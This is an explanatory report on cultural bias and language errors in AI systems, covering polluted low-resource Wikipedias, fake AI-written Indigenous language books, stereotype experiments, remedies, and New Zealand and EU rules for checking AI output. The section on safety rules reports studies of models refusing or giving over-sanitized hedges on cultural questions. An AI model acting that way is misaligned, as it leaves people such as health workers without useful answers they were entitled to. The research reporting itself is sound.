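Developers collect much of their training text from the internet, including Wikipedia. If someone publishes a model's poor translation there, the next model may learn from it. Large Wikipedias have many editors who can catch such translations. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding Hallucinations to Wikipedia Articles* describes a non-profit organisation that paid translators and used language models to automate most of the work. Editors noticed that some translations had introduced errors.

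On 12 September 2025, Wikipedia's Language Committee accepted a proposal to close the Greenlandic Wikipedia. According to the decision, copied on a forum in *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, Greenlandic is an official language with roughly 60,000 speakers, but only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed in two decades. Most articles were short or unintelligible. Experimental translation programs and, later, tools such as Google Translate had often produced nonsense, which the only active administrator had to find and delete.

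Besides machine-made text, the committee cited the lack of a community and an apparently negative attitude in Greenland towards the project as reasons for the closure. The decision shows how text of this kind can build up even in a language with tens of thousands of speakers, if almost none of them are checking it. It does not establish that any of the nonsense ended up in a model.

A small amount of bad text can have a large effect on a low-resource language. The AmericasNLP training set for Wayuunaiki contained 59,715 sentences. Six hundred machine-written Wayuunaiki articles of 100 sentences each would exceed that total, while the same amount of text would be negligible in English.

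Researchers sometimes deliberately train models on machine-translated text. The Waikato team could not find a good set of Māori questions and answers, so it translated about 30% of an English set with Google Translate. A native speaker judged such translations poor, and the models trained on them gave poor answers. The experiment does not isolate the cause, because the team's other Māori data were also limited.

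Machine-made text can do harm, but *Improving Indigenous Language Machine Translation with Synthetic Data and Language-Specific Preprocessing* (2026) reports that well-curated artificial translations can substantially improve a translation system. The developers of such a system know which sentences are artificial and can choose which to use, whereas machine-made text on the open internet is rarely labelled.

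Software may be able to filter out some machine-translated Māori. The Waikato researchers trained a small model to distinguish authentic Māori from machine translations with about 98% accuracy. This figure may overstate the model's ability, because the two kinds of text also differed in topic. The authentic example in the report is a formal greeting, while the translated one is about an algorithm. The model also tended to label short sentences as machine translations, so it could discard genuine Māori.

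### Books that teach the wrong words

Sellers have also put machine-generated text into language-learning books. Laurie McLeod-Shabogesic coordinates language work for the Anishinabek Nation in Ontario. In Anishinabek News' *Fraudulent Anishinaabemowin resources a serious concern*, she describes a book of common verbs in Ojibwe, a First Nations language also known as Anishinaabemowin. She says the sellers invent an author who claims to be a lifelong teacher, and change the author's name and community to suit each language. Academica's *How AI impacts Indigenous language learning resources, intellectual property* adds that she ordered the book from Amazon and found it "riddled with inaccurate translations". There are similar books for learners of Plains Cree, Inuktitut and Yurok.

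In a draft report, *AI – Artificial Idiocy, not Intelligence* (2024), University of Alberta linguist Antti Arppe calls the books in the Plains Cree series fraudulent and their contents gibberish. He could find sample pages only for the volume on adjectives, a suspicious topic because Plains Cree mostly uses verbs where English uses adjectives. Amazon removed a questionable Plains Cree book after journalists contacted the company, according to APTN News' *Amazon removes questionable Plains Cree language book*. An Amazon spokesperson said the company's guidelines cover all books, whether or not AI wrote them.

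These reports rely on people who know the languages to identify the books as AI-written, and none includes an admission by a seller. The errors harm learners whether a person or a model made them.

### What a wrong word does

Someone learning English from a bad book will soon hear the correct word from other people, but a learner of a language with few speakers may hear the language only in a weekly class, or may be learning alone in a city far from the community. Parents and teachers who learn from such a book may pass its mistakes on to children, and people who have learned from the same book can confirm each other's errors. McLeod-Shabogesic worries most about new learners who trust the book and later feel "hurt and discouraged" when they try to use what they have learned. Some may give up, and they are hard to replace when a language has few learners.

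A model can also change a language without inventing any words. If its training text mixes several varieties, as the Nahuatl text did, its output may combine them into a mixture that no community speaks. Learners might then take this for the standard form, especially if they see it in print. The Waikato report uses the term "ChatGPT reo" for output that has valid structure but is not culturally authentic.

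Few people can catch these mistakes, and those best able to are often the people who teach the language. Fewer than 460 people speak the variety of Otomí in the AmericasNLP test, and not all of them will read it or want to spend time correcting a machine's output. Many of the languages in the competition have no standard spelling, so even a fluent reader may be unsure whether an unfamiliar form is an error or another community's usage. Linguists can help, but the work is slow. Arppe wrote that getting the books withdrawn would require showing "systematically" that they were fraudulent, whereas a seller can generate another one in minutes.

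### Where models are usable

Models do better when the input already contains most of the answer. In the Waikato tests, mT5 almost perfectly converted doubled vowels in Māori text, an older way of showing vowel length, into vowels with macrons. It also did reasonably well at restoring missing macrons, although it returned *Kati* where the original had *Kāti*. A Māori writer could save typing by using a tool like this and correcting its few mistakes.

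The researchers gave models an article in Māori and asked questions about it, with mixed results. NeMo, a model by Mistral and Nvidia, gave reasonable answers in Māori. The smallest version of Llama 3.1, asked what a *korowai* (cloak) is for, replied with what looks like the Māori word for chocolate. Both models date from July 2024, and today's leading models would probably do much better, but the results show how much two models of the same age can differ in one language.

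Speech recognition was the strongest area. The largest version of OpenAI's Whisper transcribed Māori so well that the researchers saw no need to train it further. It also handled a television programme of over 24 minutes that switched between Māori and English. AI scribes depend on this ability, but a clinical note must also get the meaning right. In a recording about Ranginui, the sky father, Whisper still mistakenly wrote *e tū nei* ("who stands here") as "e Tūnei", which looks like part of a name. A Māori speaker would spot this immediately, but a clinician who didn't speak Māori might copy it into the notes.

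## Where does the bias come from, and can developers reduce it?

A developer could try to make a model less Western by changing its training text, the people who rate its answers or the safety rules that restrict those answers. Researchers have run controlled experiments on training text, but they have mostly inferred the effects of raters and safety rules from the behaviour of finished models.

### Training text

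The most common explanation is that Western writers and the English language dominate pretraining text. Plum and colleagues call this a major reason for models' narrow outlook, but the evidence is usually indirect. *DiSCo* (2026) had six models choose among 12 cultures without any information about the user. They chose Britain or the United States about 35% of the time, twice what an even split would give. Because all six leaned the same way, *DiSCo* attributes the bias to imbalanced training data rather than any one model's design, but similar tuning methods could also explain the shared lean. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026) reports a stronger lean in Google's Gemma-2-9B, where 60% of default answers were closest to American or British culture.

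*LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) added "I am from" and a country to a neutral conversation and counted how often the answer changed. If a model assumed that its users were American, naming the United States should have changed the fewest answers. Naming the United States never changed the fewest, and for two of the models it changed the most. The models' default may be a mixture of widely shared English-language material that doesn't match any one country.

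Experiments give firmer evidence about stereotypes. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested more than 780 model versions saved at different stages of training. They compared the probabilities the models assigned to paired English sentences, such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent" in place of "lazy". In the smallest OLMo 2 model, the preference for stereotypes rose most steeply in the first 7% of pretraining, while the model was still learning basic language, and then changed little. The models tended to prefer stereotypes whose words occurred together more often in the training text.

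Yahia and colleagues also compared 25 models that differed only in their training text. The choice of text affected the models' bias scores, but in ways that are hard to predict. Some developers filter text for quality by keeping only the documents that a program rates highly. One such filter raised the stereotype score by 3.7 percentage points on one collection of text and lowered it by 1.85 points on another. Removing Reddit brought the gender scores closer to even, but moved the race scores in opposite directions on two tests.

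### The IndoBias experiment

In *IndoBias*, Hanif, Azmi and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in Indonesia. They trained a small language model, IndoBERT, from scratch on six mixes of text for 500,000 steps each, and measured its bias every 25,000 steps.

The test has 544 pairs of sentences, such as "Sundanese people are known as friendly in daily social interactions" and the same sentence with "stiff". At least three of five Indonesian annotators had to recognise the stereotype before a pair could go into the test. GPT-5 then translated the pairs into Javanese, Sundanese and Makasar, and a native speaker of each language corrected the translations. The score is:

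bias score = pairs in which the model finds the stereotype more likely ÷ all pairs

A model with no overall preference scores 0.5.

| Training text | Final result |
|---|---|
| Indonesian web pages | 0.585 |
| Indonesian Wikipedia | 0.555 |
| Indonesian news | 0.546 |
| 80% Indonesian Wikipedia, 10% Javanese and 10% Sundanese Wikipedia | Higher than Indonesian Wikipedia alone, in every language tested |
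| 80% Indonesian web pages, 10% Javanese and 10% Sundanese web pages | Mostly higher than Indonesian web pages alone |
| 60% Indonesian web pages, 20% Javanese and 20% Sundanese text, half from the web and half from Wikipedia | Lower in Indonesian, mostly higher in the other languages |

Edited text produced less bias than unfiltered web pages, but did not remove it. The scores correspond to a preference for the stereotype in 318 of 544 pairs after training on web pages, 302 after Wikipedia and 297 after news. These differences are small, and only one model was trained on each mix. When Yahia and colleagues compared ten models that differed only in their random settings, overall scores on one English test varied by 3.94 percentage points, about the same as the 3.9-point gap between the web and news models in *IndoBias*. The two experiments used different models and tests, but repeat runs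 might well change the order of the three sources.

Adding local languages mostly made the model more biased. Part of the rise in its bias score may reflect better comprehension. A model that can't read Javanese will choose more or less at random and score about 0.5, so its score can rise as it learns the language. But better comprehension can't explain why adding Javanese and Sundanese Wikipedia also raised the score in Indonesian, since the model already had plenty of Indonesian text to learn from. Hanif and colleagues suggest that text in local languages carries local stereotypes.

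The experiment measures stereotypes that Indonesians hold about one another, not Western bias, so a model could do well on it and still give American advice about a family quarrel. The pairs also leave out peoples too little known to have a widely recognised stereotype. Hanif and colleagues tested some of these separately by asking finished models to assign traits to people from 336 groups, including ethnic groups, religions and universities. Qwen3-8B rated the Korowai, a marginalised people of Papua, below the Javanese and Sundanese on basic needs and wellbeing. The researchers did not run this test on the six training mixes, so the experiment can't show which texts produce such ratings.

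### Tuning and raters

Yahia and colleagues found that tuning after pretraining hardly changed overall stereotype scores. But Czolgowski and Iyasele cite a study by David Rozado in which most chat models had left-leaning political preferences, while the versions before tuning were comparatively neutral. These findings are compatible because a stereotype is an association between words, which a model can absorb from text, whereas a political opinion may depend more on how the model has learned to answer questions. Advice about family or work is probably more like an opinion than a stereotype, so tuning may affect Western bias in advice more than the stereotype tests suggest.

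In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label the cultural content in 5.6 million items from datasets for each stage of training. The share with cultural content was 65% in a pretraining collection, 12% in a set of example instructions, 18% in a set for training on preferences and under 1% in a set for teaching step-by-step reasoning. Some of the fall may come from the sampling, because English made up only about 12% of the pretraining sample, far less than in many real collections. But the share also fell within subjects such as the humanities and arts, where it went from 88% in pretraining to 49% in the instructions and 36% in the preference data. Adding languages widened the range of places covered but didn't raise the overall share of cultural material.

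These figures describe datasets and don't measure how much cultural knowledge a model loses during tuning. The labels are also rough, because human annotators often disagreed about what counted as cultural.

The claim that Western raters make models more Western is also an inference. Czolgowski and Iyasele repeat the usual argument that raters reward answers that fit their own culture. A direct test would tune copies of one model on ratings from different peoples and compare the results. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, come closest to showing that the choice of raters matters. When they removed raters who answered inconsistently, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, but they selected raters by consistency, not culture. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) found similar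 preferences across all the demographic groups it recorded among 550 raters, though it recommends recruiting from a wider range of cultures.

### Safety rules and evasive answers

Safety training may suppress cultural content along with abuse. Veselovsky and colleagues found that GPT-4o declined to answer 64% of questions about cities and 32% of questions about names when the prompt gave no cultural context. They attribute this to safeguards against cultural bias. That explanation is plausible, but it is again an inference. Refusing may also have been sensible, because the model can't tell which names are common "here" without knowing the location.

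*AlignCultura* (2026) counts "over-sanitization", meaning refusals or hedging so vague that the cultural content disappears. CultureLLM, a model tuned on cultural data, did this on 14.1% of prompts, about as often as it stereotyped people (13.7%). If a health worker asks about mourning customs and the model says only that "practices vary", it avoids a stereotype but tells the worker nothing useful. The count doesn't show which part of training caused the over-sanitization.

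Safety filters can also let harmful text through. In *Debiasing large language models*, Yogarajan, Dobbie and Keegan tested a filter and a standard bias score on 101 machine-written texts about Māori, Pacific and white New Zealanders. Three annotators had agreed that 41 of the texts were negative. The filter flagged one, which described a white New Zealander as racist and homophobic. The bias score was zero for all 101, probably because it counts words from lists that mostly reflect American and European groups.

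In a larger set of 576 texts, only two scored above zero. One said a Māori person was known as "tangata whenua" (people of the land), an ordinary and respectful term. A text calling a Pacific person a savage and a cannibal scored zero. Newer filters may be better at catching insults, but a clean score from an imported test may not mean much for a clinic in New Zealand.

### Naming the culture

Naming a country had mixed results in surveys, but it works better when a question has a definite local answer. Veselovsky and colleagues compared questions in Turkish, Russian, French and Bengali with English versions that began "I live in" and the country's name. Models usually did more than 10 percentage points better on the English versions, and in one case 68 points better. Even a single local word, such as the name of a dish, closed much of the gap.

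Veselovsky and colleagues generated 30 stories from each of 24 prompts, with and without the country's name. Naming the country also made the stories more alike in all five models tested, although GPT-4o's increase was within the margin of error. A language model acting as judge rated the stories from prompts that named the country as more stereotypical. A teacher who adds "set in a Māori community" to a prompt might therefore get more Māori words but a more predictable plot.

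Developers who can change a model's internal calculations have another option, called steering. They record the numbers inside the model as it processes prompts that name a culture, and do the same for prompts that don't. The difference between the averages is then added while the model writes:

adjusted state = original state + α × (average with the culture named − average without it)

The number α controls the strength of the effect. In Veselovsky and colleagues' experiments, steered stories kept their variety and were less stereotypical than stories from prompts that named the country. *Learning Cultural Vectors for Cross-Cultural Generation* (2026) compared a related method with ordinary retraining. The method was at least as faithful to the culture as retraining in 15 of 16 countries and exaggerated less, although the average gain in faithfulness was under 5%.

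Steering can't supply knowledge that a model lacks. A clinic using a commercial chatbot usually can't steer the model, and an adjustment for "Australia" would not represent any particular Aboriginal nation.

### Looking things up

In retrieval, software searches a collection of documents for passages related to a question and adds them to the prompt. *Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Kinney and colleagues, 2025) compared a collection of cultural facts with a general web search. On questions about Ethiopia, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 60.3% without retrieval, at best 62.9% with the collection, and 74.2% with web search. Without retrieval, it named Real Madrid as Ethiopia's most popular sports team, but web search led it to the right answer, Ethiopian Coffee.

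But web search also led to more stereotyping. In another test, the researchers told Gemini that someone was "a fighter" and asked for the person's nationality. The only fair answer was that it couldn't tell, but Gemini chose the stereotypical nationality considerably more often with web search than without it. Nine people from each of ten national cultures also rated how culturally informed its stories were, and neither kind of retrieval made a significant difference.

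Vetting the documents should reduce the risk of importing stereotypes, but the collection must also cover the subject. About a quarter of the entries in one source that Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues used were about the United States. The search software can also fail. For *Māori Data Sovereignty in AI Development*, University of Waikato researchers gave models documents in Māori, but the tool that selected the passages did not seem to have Māori in its vocabulary. Many of the answers were nonsense or "I dont know".

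The Waikato report's summary gives the best model's accuracy on "culturally curated queries" as 82%. This figure is hard to reconcile with the appendix, which lists five questions for the article used to test that model, because the percentage of correct answers out of five must be a multiple of 20.

### Training on local data

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. For *Aligned but Flattened*, researchers fine-tuned six small models on World Values Survey answers from 20 people in each of 14 countries. The models' answers then matched those of other people in the survey better, by between 1.7 and 11.9 points out of 100. The researchers also measured how much answers varied between people from different countries:

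diversity = 100 × (1 − average similarity of answers from people in different countries)

The real respondents scored 37.9. The models scored between 17.5 and 31.2 before fine-tuning and between 0.5 and 10.6 afterwards. The fine-tuned models had improved largely by giving the most common answer. When asked how often they attended religious services, 39% of the real respondents chose the same option, and the fine-tuned models mostly gave that answer regardless of whom they were meant to represent.

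This is a poor remedy for Indigenous peoples, whose views may differ from the national majority's. If the 20 New Zealanders reflected the population, only three or four would be Māori. The 20 Australians might include one Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander person.

Fine-tuning can also move the error to other people. Czolgowski and Iyasele trained a Polish model on the five groups it had matched worst, using fewer than 1,200 examples and less than 15 minutes on one graphics card. The mismatch fell by 16.8%, and all five groups benefited. But the worst-matched groups were now elderly Chinese people instead of elderly Americans.

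Training on local text can also add local prejudices. Hanif and colleagues compared three models adapted for South-East Asian languages with the general models their developers had started from. The adapted models preferred Indonesian stereotypes more often, by an average of 2 to 6 percentage points. This comparison is weaker evidence than the six training runs, because the developers had changed many things at once.

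### Changing the raters

The evidence for diversifying raters is the thinnest. Sahu and colleagues found cultural content in 50% of PRISM, a set of ratings and conversations from a multilingual community, compared with 18% of the more widely used preference data. PRISM therefore gives a model more opportunities to learn about culture, but this finding does not show that models tuned on it write better about any group.

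The way developers combine ratings also affects bias. Suppose a company recruits raters who reflect Australia's population and randomly assigns ten of them to each answer. About two-thirds of the panels would have no Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander member, and most of the rest would have only one, whom the other nine could outvote. Recruiting more Indigenous raters would help only if the company also gave their judgment extra weight on subjects that concern their people.

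### Models that communities govern

Some Indigenous organisations would rather build their own tools than wait for companies to improve theirs. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, developed speech recognition for the Māori language, for which volunteers recorded about 300 hours of speech in ten days in 2018. Under its Kaitiakitanga License, named after the Māori word for guardianship, Te Hiku acts as a guardian of the data and restricts what others may do with it. In Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000's *Big Tech Colon-AI-lism* (2026), Te Hiku's chief technology officer, Keoni Mahelona, discussed the problems that arise when large companies bring their own solutions to Indigenous languages.

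Speech recognition is a favourable case because the software has to transcribe spoken Māori but doesn't have to account for why a family might want to take a placenta home. A general chatbot needs far more text and computing power. The Waikato report argues that sovereign Māori models, which Māori would control, are "a cultural and political necessity", but also documents how difficult they are to build. Meta used 16,000 specialised chips to train its largest Llama 3.1 model. At the report's price of US$25,000 to US$30,000 each, the chips alone would cost US$400 million to US$480 million.

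The Waikato team worked mainly with gaming graphics cards. To fit models onto them, it stored the models' parameters less precisely and trained only a small number of added parameters. The results were mostly poor. After further training on Māori theses and machine-translated examples, the model InternLM2 tended to translate questions instead of answering them. Asked in Māori for a prayer to open a meeting, it replied in English, "send us a prayer for the general meeting". The team blamed poor or limited data and concluded that retrieval from carefully chosen Māori texts was more promising.

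Running a model locally means a community doesn't have to share its documents with a company. But the Waikato team started with models from companies such as Meta, Google and Mistral, so it had no control over their pretraining. If stereotypes form as early as Yahia and colleagues found, they are already in such a model when a community begins adapting it.

### Coverage and consent

The case for improving general models instead is that they would reach more people sooner. OpenAI's Whisper, for example, already transcribes Māori well. A company that adds a language can offer it to everyone who uses its product, including peoples who have no organisation like Te Hiku. A community model that may be ready in five years is not much use to someone who needs a rough translation today.

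However, better coverage requires data that communities may not want to share. Some knowledge is only for certain families or ceremonies. A company might also use a community's recordings to build a product and sell it back to them, and it can't reliably remove one people's stories from a model after training. The Waikato researchers see outside models' growing skill in Māori as a sign of "a critical loss of sovereignty over the very language". Indigenous data principles such as CARE and OCAP give communities authority over whether and how their data is used.

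If a community refuses to share its texts, the model will still answer questions about it, using whatever outsiders have written. The community could share everyday sentences and withhold restricted knowledge, but this might produce a model that writes the language fluently and has little information about the culture. Retrieval is a partial compromise because the community can keep its texts in a separate collection, decide who may search it and remove a text later. The retrieved passages still go to the model with each question, so the community must either run the model itself or trust the company that does.

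### How much is left for people to catch

None of these remedies comes close to removing cultural errors. With web search, Gemini still got about a quarter of the questions about Ethiopia wrong. CultureLLM made at least one cultural mistake on 41.2% of prompts in *AlignCultura*. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the most accurate detailed stories about India, but they averaged 3.9 errors each, including faulty language and plot holes, and halving that number would still leave about two errors per thousand words.

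These figures come from different tests, and many of the models were small or are now outdated. Today's leading models contain more information and probably make fewer factual mistakes. No comparable figures exist for drafts about Indigenous peoples, but error rates are likely to be higher where less text exists and where communities have good reasons not to provide more.

The remaining errors may also be harder to spot. Filters remove some insults, and fine-tuning can replace an obviously foreign answer with the national majority's view. A leaflet that spells Māori words correctly but repeats a familiar stereotype may look more trustworthy than one that misspells them but contains no stereotype. Clinics and schools should therefore expect cultural errors in routine drafts, even fluent ones with no factual mistakes.

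## What checks on AI outputs do institutions require?

Hospitals, professional regulators and universities can't remove cultural errors from a commercial model, so most of them tell whoever uses an AI draft to check it. Their rules differ on who must check, what to check for, whether the checker needs cultural knowledge, and what happens when the check fails.

### Who checks, and for what

Health New Zealand, which runs the country's public hospitals, forbids staff to use generative AI for clinical decisions or personalised patient advice, or to enter confidential information into tools it hasn't approved. For other uses, staff are "fully responsible for checking the information generated" and must acknowledge that they used AI. Parts of the guidance are out of date, such as a reference to Bard, which Google renamed Gemini in 2024, but the rules are current. Digital Watch's *Health New Zealand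 issues guidance on use of generative AI* lists the same rules in the version that Health New Zealand had republished by May 2026.

Doctors also answer to their regulator, the Medical Council of New Zealand, which published *Guidance on using artificial intelligence (AI) in patient care* in March 2026. In Australia, Ahpra's *Meeting your professional obligations when using Artificial Intelligence in healthcare*, last reviewed in August 2024, covers all registered health professions. The New Zealand College of Midwives is a professional association, so its July 2026 statement offers midwives guidance, but the College can't take away their registration. Outside health care, Education New Zealand, the government agency that promotes New Zealand to foreign students, has *AI User Guidelines* for its staff.

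| | Who checks | What they check | Cultural knowledge | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health New Zealand | The member of staff using the tool | The information generated | Not required | The member of staff is responsible |
| Medical Council | The doctor | Accuracy, and whether the output suits the patient | Not mentioned | The doctor is responsible |
| Ahpra | The practitioner | For AI scribes, the accuracy and relevance of the notes | An understanding of bias in AI | The practitioner is responsible |
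| College of Midwives | The midwife | Accuracy | Part of midwifery practice in general | The midwife is accountable and should report concerns |
| Education New Zealand | The user, with the agency's Māori team if Māori data is involved | Risks to Māori data before entering it; recommendations before acting on them | Comes from the Māori team | Staff report information breaches to the privacy officers |

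### Accuracy without cultural safety

The maternity leaflet about the placenta would satisfy most of these rules. Writing it requires no patient information, and it contains no clinical decision or personal advice, so Health New Zealand would let staff draft it with a chatbot and check the result. Because the leaflet is accurate, a midwife who checked only its accuracy would have done what the guidance requires.

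Health New Zealand warns its staff that models may misrepresent Māori and that poor support for te reo Māori can lead to misunderstanding. It also warns that public tools are unlikely to respect Māori data sovereignty (the right of Māori to govern data about them). But it doesn't require a check for any of these problems, such as having a fluent speaker read machine-written Māori before patients see it. A nurse who can't read te reo Māori is still fully responsible for a translation into it.

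The guidance also says that a model can give different answers to the same prompt, and concludes that checking answers for accuracy is "ineffective, even using the identical prompt". This is confusing, but it presumably means that asking the model again doesn't verify its first answer, since otherwise the passage would contradict the duty to check. Staff therefore need an independent source. They can look up a drug dose in a formulary, but often no equivalent reference exists for what a particular family would want after a birth or a death.

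The Medical Council goes further in one respect, saying that doctors should check accuracy "as far as is reasonably practicable" and also confirm that the output is appropriate for the individual patient. A doctor could reasonably take this to include the patient's culture, and the Council also tells doctors to make sure that hidden biases don't worsen existing inequities. Yet the guidance never mentions cultural safety, even though Curtis and colleagues wrote their 2019 review of the subject for the same Council. Doctors' general duty to practise in a culturally safe way still applies, but the guidance doesn't indicate that they should consider it when they read an AI draft.

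One of the Council's record-keeping rules may discourage doctors from rejecting an AI's recommendation, because it makes disagreeing with the AI more work than agreeing. If AI influences a clinical decision, the doctor should record that they used it. If the doctor rejects its recommendation and this has significant implications for the patient, they should also record why.

Ahpra tells practitioners to support the health and safety of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people by understanding the bias that AI can contain and using AI only when appropriate. The practitioner decides what is appropriate, although under Ahpra's own health strategy, Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people determine whether care is culturally safe.

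The College of Midwives comes closest to setting a cultural standard. It expects midwives to follow Tūranga Kaupapa, a set of Māori cultural competencies for midwifery, when they use AI. It treats informed consent as part of families' authority over their language and health information, and warns that using te reo Māori must not cause confusion in clinical records. It also encourages maternity services to involve Māori partners and consumers in evaluating AI systems. However, the only check it sets for the draft itself is for accuracy.

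### Rules that apply before the model writes

Education New Zealand requires staff to work with its Māori team to manage the risks before they enter Māori data, which includes data about Māori language, culture and environments. This brings in people with relevant knowledge and can prevent a disclosure that no later check could undo. But the requirement covers only what staff enter into the model. Staff who enter no Māori data can still receive a draft that misrepresents Māori, and the guidelines don't require them to send it to the Māori team.

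Monash University, in Australia, is stricter. It says AI tools "should not currently be used" for work with Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander knowledges, cultures or data. The university argues that most of the relevant training text was written about Indigenous peoples rather than by them, and that some of it entered datasets without consent. It adds that Indigenous knowledge comes with relationships, responsibilities and community protocols. On this view, checking the output afterwards is not enough, because a lecturer could correct every factual mistake in a machine-written account of a ceremony and still have no right to circulate it.

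The word "currently" leaves room to change the ban as Monash works with Indigenous colleagues on how AI might represent their knowledge. It is not always clear what the ban covers. Someone who uses AI to correct the grammar in an essay on land rights is arguably engaging with Aboriginal culture, and an Aboriginal student may want to use AI for work on their own community. The ban also depends on staff recognising that a task falls under it. A lecturer who asks a model for a short history of Australian farming might not think of Aboriginal land management, and the model might leave it out too. This kind of erasure is most likely when nobody has mentioned Indigenous people, which is also when nobody would think of the ban.

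### What happens when a check fails

Most of the rules name the responsible person, but they don't specify who should correct a leaflet that has already gone out or whether anyone should tell the families who received it. The College of Midwives does ask midwives to report concerns and adverse outcomes through their organisation, which could reveal that several clinics have the same problem.

In New Zealand, patients can also complain to a commissioner if a service does not meet the Code of Health and Disability Services Consumers' Rights, which entitles them to services that take account of the needs, values and beliefs of Māori. This right applies whether a person or a machine wrote the text. But someone has to notice the problem and have the time and confidence to pursue it. For example, a family that reads in a leaflet that staff dispose of the placenta may never ask for it.

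Institutions enforce their rules about tools more firmly than their rules about content. According to the New Zealand College of Midwives' *AI in midwifery practice* (2025), Health New Zealand's policy prohibits its employees from relying on clinical records generated by unapproved AI. A hospital midwife therefore couldn't rely on notes that a community colleague had generated with such a tool, however carefully the colleague had checked them. In March 2026 the Public Service Association, New Zealand's largest trade union, criticised a Health New Zealand memo that threatened staff with discipline for writing notes with free AI tools. The union argued that threats would lead staff to hide the practice and that they needed clear guidance and training instead. Health New Zealand has good reason to keep patients' details out of free chatbots, but if the union is right, colleagues won't know which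 notes need a closer look.

### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is the most detailed legal description of human oversight. It applies only to "high-risk" systems, which include many used in education, employment and law enforcement, and AI in products such as medical devices. A chatbot that drafts leaflets would probably not count as high-risk.

The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, is mainly about how developers must build a system. They must supply it in a form that enables the people overseeing it to:

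- understand what it can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

These powers go well beyond reading a draft, since the last two let people reject the system altogether. Only remote biometric identification systems require a second reviewer. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses.

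*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act focuses on developers and doesn't adequately address how systems are designed or the setting in which people use them, both of which cause the bias. A duty to make people aware of the bias is also difficult to enforce. Developers can display a warning, but they can't give tired staff more time for each case.

Article 14 is meant to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It doesn't mention culture, but those risks could include discrimination against an Indigenous people, so the article could matter to the Sámi of Sweden and Finland, who live in the EU. Suppose a Swedish university uses AI to score applicants, and it marks down a young Sámi woman because she spent two years herding reindeer with her family. The staff member overseeing the system can override the score, but if they also regard herding as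 a gap in her record, they won't see the low score as a malfunction.

Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect for most high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force six days earlier postponed it. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as education and employment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) cites delays in preparing technical standards as one reason for the changes. The same law also weakened a training duty. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now have to take measures to support that understanding.

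### AI scribes in New Zealand

New Zealand hospitals already depend on human review every day because they use AI scribes, which record a consultation and draft notes for the clinician to check. In September 2023, Health New Zealand told staff not to use tools such as ChatGPT for patient documentation, McBeth (2023) reported in *Te Whatu Ora advises against using Generative AI in health*. It later endorsed the paid Enterprise version of a scribe called Heidi. By 1 March 2026, every emergency department in the country was using an AI scribe, according to McBeth (2026) in *1250 ED clinicians nationwide using AI-powered scribe*. Health New Zealand was also arranging more than 1,000 further licences, mostly for mental health teams.

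The published results mainly cover productivity and morale. In a two-month pilot with ten clinicians at Hawke's Bay, doctors saw an average of one extra patient per shift. At Middlemore Hospital in Auckland, 80% of surveyed staff said the scribe improved productivity or efficiency. These figures don't show how accurate the notes were, or whether they were as good for Māori patients as for others. The figures also suggest that doctors spent at least some of the saved time seeing more patients instead of checking notes.

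In IT Brief's *AI scribe tool being used in emergency departments* (2026), a republished RNZ story, Sylvia Boys, vice-president of the senior doctors' union, described two kinds of error an AI scribe can make. It can misinterpret what a doctor says aloud during an examination, partly because doctors don't speak to patients the way they write notes. It can also mix up patients when colleagues interrupt to discuss someone else. The doctor is well placed to catch both errors because they were in the room, which makes a scribe's note much easier to review than a leaflet about other people's customs.

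Having been in the room helps a clinician less when checking how the scribe interpreted what a patient said. Suppose a woman tells a mental health nurse that she has heard her grandmother's voice since the *tangi* (funeral), and the scribe writes "auditory hallucinations". A nurse checking for accuracy might leave the phrase in, because the woman did report hearing a voice. But some Māori regard hearing from a dead relative as normal, and the note describes it as a symptom to every clinician who reads her file.

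The main New Zealand survey of scribe users comes from the University of Otago and predates the national rollout. *Using AI scribes in New Zealand primary care consultations* (Ballantyne, Style and colleagues, 2025) reports 197 responses from people working in primary care, collected in February and March 2024. Most were general practitioners (GPs), and 70 had used a scribe. Of those who answered each question, 80% found the tool helpful or very helpful and 56% said it changed the dynamics of the consultation. Forty-three said it saved time, although users also said they had to edit the notes and that the tool had problems with New Zealand accents and te reo Māori. Ninety-three respondents were worried about errors or omissions.

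Only 35 users, or 59% of those who answered, said they asked for patients' consent, and 66% had read the tool's terms and conditions. Style told eHealthNews.nz that clinicians who haven't read the important terms can't properly obtain consent, because they don't know what the patient would be agreeing to. The sample was small and people chose whether to take part, so the percentages may not represent all New Zealand GPs. The survey measured concern about errors, not how often they occurred.

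A larger British survey, *Ambient AI in primary care*, received responses from 141 GPs who were using scribes in August 2025, 86% of whom used Heidi. Of the 141, 32% said errors occurred often or always, and 14% reported errors with significant or critical implications. Users said errors were most common in consultations with several people, with complex histories or in languages other than English. All three could easily apply to a Māori elder who comes with family and speaks partly in te reo. Only 63% of the GPs routinely asked for consent, little better than in New Zealand.

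In *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, Canadian researchers rated the notes from six AI scribes as good to excellent, but the scribes repeatedly left out information. The researchers concluded that clinicians still needed to review and edit every tool's notes. To find an omission, a clinician has to remember what the patient said, which is harder if they don't review the notes until the end of a shift.

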